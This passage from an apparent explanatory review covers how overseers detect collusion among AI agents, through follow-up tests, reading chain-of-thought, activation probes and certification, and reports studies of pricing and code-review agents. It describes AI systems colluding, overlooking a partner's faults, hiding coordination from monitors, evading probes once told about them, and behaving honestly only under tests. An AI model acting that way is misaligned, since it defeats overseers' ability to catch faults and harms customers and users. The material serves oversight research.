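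That improvement depends on the two tests' errors being independent. If a pair looks suspicious because it always receives easy code, the same screen will flag it again next month. The follow-up test should therefore measure something different.

How much evidence the overseer needs also depends on the response it is considering. Separating two models is a minor step, and a one-in-four chance of collusion may well justify it. Retraining or withdrawing a model is more drastic, so the overseer should run a follow-up test first.

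### Testing a flagged pair

A good follow-up test checks whether the flagged reviewer is colluding or just can't see the faults. The overseer can give it work containing known faults, some planted and some found in random checks, under three conditions: attributed to its partner, attributed to a stranger, and in a fresh session with no partner and a reward for every fault found.

| Alone, with a reward | Stranger's name | Partner's name | Likely explanation |
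|---|---|---|---|
| Finds most | Reports most | Reports few | It favours its partner |
| Finds most | Reports few | Reports few | It is lenient with everyone |
| Finds few | Reports few | Reports few | It can't recognise the faults, or hides that it can |

If the reviewer favours its partner, the forced-defection test described earlier can show whether a threat of punishment is the reason. If the reviewer is lenient with everyone, the overseer should look first at the rewards and instructions, which may have taught the reviewer to be lenient. The last row is ambiguous because a reviewer that deliberately ignores faults in every session looks the same as one that can't see them.

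### Reading the reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer could read this chain of thought for signs of a scheme. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) studied how well such reasoning matches behaviour when models collude. They tested nine models in the market from Fish and colleagues. Each run had two or three copies of one model as sellers and lasted 300 rounds.

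Their measure of collusion compares the average profit $\bar\pi$ with the competitive profit $\pi^{N}$ and the monopoly profit $\pi^{M}$:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

Zero is competition, 1 is full collusion, and a negative value means that the sellers earned less than competitors would.

Lee and Park then compared the reasoning with the behaviour in two ways. To measure structural faithfulness, they used another model to list the causes and effects each seller mentioned, such as "my competitor's price affects my profit". They checked which of these links appeared in the data by testing whether past values of one quantity help predict another. A score of 1 means the two sets of links agree completely. To measure the intent gap, they classified both the wording and the price in each round as competitive, cooperative or neutral, and calculated how far the two distributions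 differed. A gap of 0 means they are identical.

| Model | Collusion, two sellers | Collusion, three sellers | Structural faithfulness, two sellers | Intent gap, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
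| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | – | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

How much a model colluded had no significant relationship with its structural faithfulness, meaning how accurately it described the influences on its prices. GPT-5 described them most accurately and still earned more than a seller pricing competitively would. Sonnet 4.5 colluded most and described them poorly, but it was open about its intentions. In one run with three copies of Sonnet 4.5 as sellers, each copy wrote about both of its competitors, but their price histories showed only one of the six possible links between sellers.

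An honest rationale may not reveal collusion, because the same true statement can fit both honest and collusive behaviour. A seller could truthfully write that it will hold its price steady because its competitor's price affects its own, whether it is colluding or competing. A reviewer that writes "the tests pass, so I approve" may be giving a complete and accurate account of a habit that lets faults through.

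The claim in the paper's subtitle, that monitoring the reasoning "cannot detect collusion", is stronger than its evidence supports. Lee and Park did not have anyone read the reasoning and judge whether the seller was colluding, and they accept that a regulator could have recognised coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone. Their results rule out the shortcut of investigating only the models whose reasoning doesn't match their behaviour. The intent measure is also crude. It counts a price close to the competitor's last price as neutral, so two sellers that both held the monopoly price would look neutral.

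In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), Riemer, Tosato and colleagues had other models judge the reasoning of two copies of a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They identified the 50 moments that most increased the sellers' expected collusive profit and the 50 that most reduced it. They used these to find a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works, and pushed the activations one way or the other along it while the model wrote. This moved $\Delta$ from 0.01, almost perfect competition, to 0.78. A judge's estimate of the probability of collusion, based on the reasoning, stayed between 32 and 34%, and none of the seven judge models tracked the change.

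The experiment shows that a model's reasoning can fail to match its conduct, but in an ordinary scheme nobody would be altering the model's activations. When Riemer and colleagues instead instructed the sellers to collude, the reasoning did change. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) also takes a more favourable view of written reasoning, citing the price-war experiment by Fish and colleagues to conclude that it can help explain what the sellers do.

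An overseer can therefore use the reasoning to find leads. If a reviewer writes that it will overlook a fault to avoid retaliation, the overseer should run a follow-up test. Reviewers that write nothing suspicious still have to pass the other checks. Keppo and colleagues point out that competition authorities similarly act on executives' conduct because nobody can verify what executives are thinking.

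### Looking inside the models

An overseer can train a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's activations rather than its text. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) trained probes on committees of four agents, two of which secretly steered a vote. They then applied the probes to blackjack games in which one agent signalled the card count to another through innocent-looking table talk.

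The usual measure of accuracy, AUROC, is the chance that a colluding case scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method for each of four open-weight models scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on the blackjack games. A Claude Sonnet model that was given some examples and read the transcripts caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs.

In those tests the colluding agents had instructions to collude and the honest ones did not, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman (*What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, 2026) added agents that received the instruction but refused to collude. A probe trained by the method of Rose and colleagues scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, which is no better than guessing.

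Mohsin and Rahman also compared several monitors on 1,000 attempts to steer a committee. They scored every attempt before the vote, because afterwards anyone can spot a successful scheme from the result. They set each monitor to flag 1% of honest groups.

| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| A reader of every agent's public position | 5% |
| Probe trained as Rose and colleagues did | 6% |
| Language model reading the discussion | 10–25% |
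| Probe trained on agents' free choices | 45% |
| Probe trained with refusers among the honest examples | 86% |

Monitors that read the discussion did badly largely because it contained little evidence. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the secret goal in public. The best probe's 86% overstates its ability to detect collusion. When Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the text the model was processing, the probe's score at separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. In a second task, where agents reviewed code with hidden flaws, the score fell from 1.00 to 0.75.

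The probe trained on free choices comes closer to what an overseer wants. The agents it was trained on all had the same prompt, which let them choose whether to collude, so the probe could learn only from their choices. It scored 0.73 with the instruction removed. If 2% of groups collude and the probe catches 45% of them with a 1% false alarm rate, nearly half the groups it flags are guilty. But the false alarm rate may not stay at 1%. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between the committee and code-review tasks without resetting its threshold, the rate rose to between 2.5 and 4%. At 4%, fewer than one in five groups flagged by the free-choice probe would be guilty.

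Probes might still detect a goal that no prompt mentions. Mohsin and Rahman trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, and the probe with the 86% result separated these agents from honest ones with a score of 0.995. But at its original threshold, it also flagged 21 to 28% of honest groups.

Schemes that models develop by themselves are harder to catch with probes. On the game of mutual approval by Shi, Zhang and Yang, the probe did no better than guessing, while a simple count of words scored 0.89 because the agents discussed their arrangement openly. Reading the text would have failed in another setting that Rose and colleagues tested, where agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes. Rose and colleagues' own probes worked only partly on collusion that nobody had instructed.

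Agents can also make themselves harder to detect. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents about one monitor, its catch rate fell from 87% to 71%, and it fell to 55% when they told the colluders to evade it. Resetting the monitor's threshold recovered much of the loss. Probes also need access to a model's activations, and an overseer who rents a closed model online doesn't have it.

### Is parallel behaviour wrong without an agreement?

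A screen may show that firms or models behave alike and that this harms others, without showing that they agreed to anything. American courts have changed their view of whether such evidence is enough to establish collusion. In 1946 the Supreme Court ruled against tobacco companies that had charged almost identical prices for over a decade, although there was no evidence of an express agreement. In recent decades courts have looked for evidence of communication. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* in 2007, a court may dismiss a case based only on parallel conduct before it considers any evidence.

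Chassang and Ortner quote two judges on the reasons. Richard Posner wrote that the law doesn't require sellers to compete and only forbids them to agree not to. Stephen Breyer considered such pricing undesirable but saw no workable remedy, since a court can hardly order a firm to ignore how its competitors will react. Better statistics will not change courts' decisions if courts object only to agreements, but a test that innocent firms reliably pass might if courts are worried about punishing innocent firms.

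Riemer and colleagues argue that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is difficult and unstable for people, and that this reason no longer applies when AI agents can collude easily. They want agents to pass a behavioural certification before making market decisions. They discuss the objection that this holds machines to a stricter standard than executives, who may lawfully watch their competitors and respond. They reply that the law tolerated the outcome only because it couldn't prevent it.

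Others expect existing law to adapt, for instance by judging effects instead of intentions. Riemer and colleagues answer that many markets have high prices for innocent reasons, so effects alone don't show who is to blame. Certification avoids that difficulty because the tester designs the market and knows its competitive price. They also doubt that technical fixes or market pressure will solve the problem, because their sellers colluded despite random variation and instructions not to collude, and because firms have a strong incentive to adopt software that raises profits.

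Critics also doubt that simple pricing games predict behaviour in real markets. Riemer and colleagues respond that real markets have more features that help colluders, such as predictable seasons and stable competitors. That may be true, but their claim that reasoning agents are predisposed to collude is too broad. Several of Lee and Park's models priced below the competitive level, and sellers of different types often failed to coordinate in Keppo and colleagues' experiments. This variation is a good reason to test each model rather than presume that all of them collude.

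The proposed certification would test each model under a fixed prompt and with a range of partners, using unpublished tests that change often. Any later change to the prompt or model would void the certificate. Certification would also require prices near the competitive level, because low profits alone do not show that prices are competitive. When Riemer and colleagues told their sellers to avoid collusion, profits fell, but the average price rose from \$1.67 to \$1.90, so both the firms and their customers were worse off.

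An overseer doesn't need to prove an agreement and can set the legal dispute aside. The certification is still worth borrowing, and an overseer could do so by testing reviewers on known faults, with several partners, before deployment and after every change.

A model that recognises a test might check honestly only during the test. Riemer and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen cars whose software reduced emissions only during tests. They suggest using probes to detect whether a model represents its situation as a test, then steering its activations away from that representation. An overseer who tried this would first have to show that the probe detects recognition of a test, not just wording that tests share. Mohsin and Rahman found this kind of error in probes for collusion.
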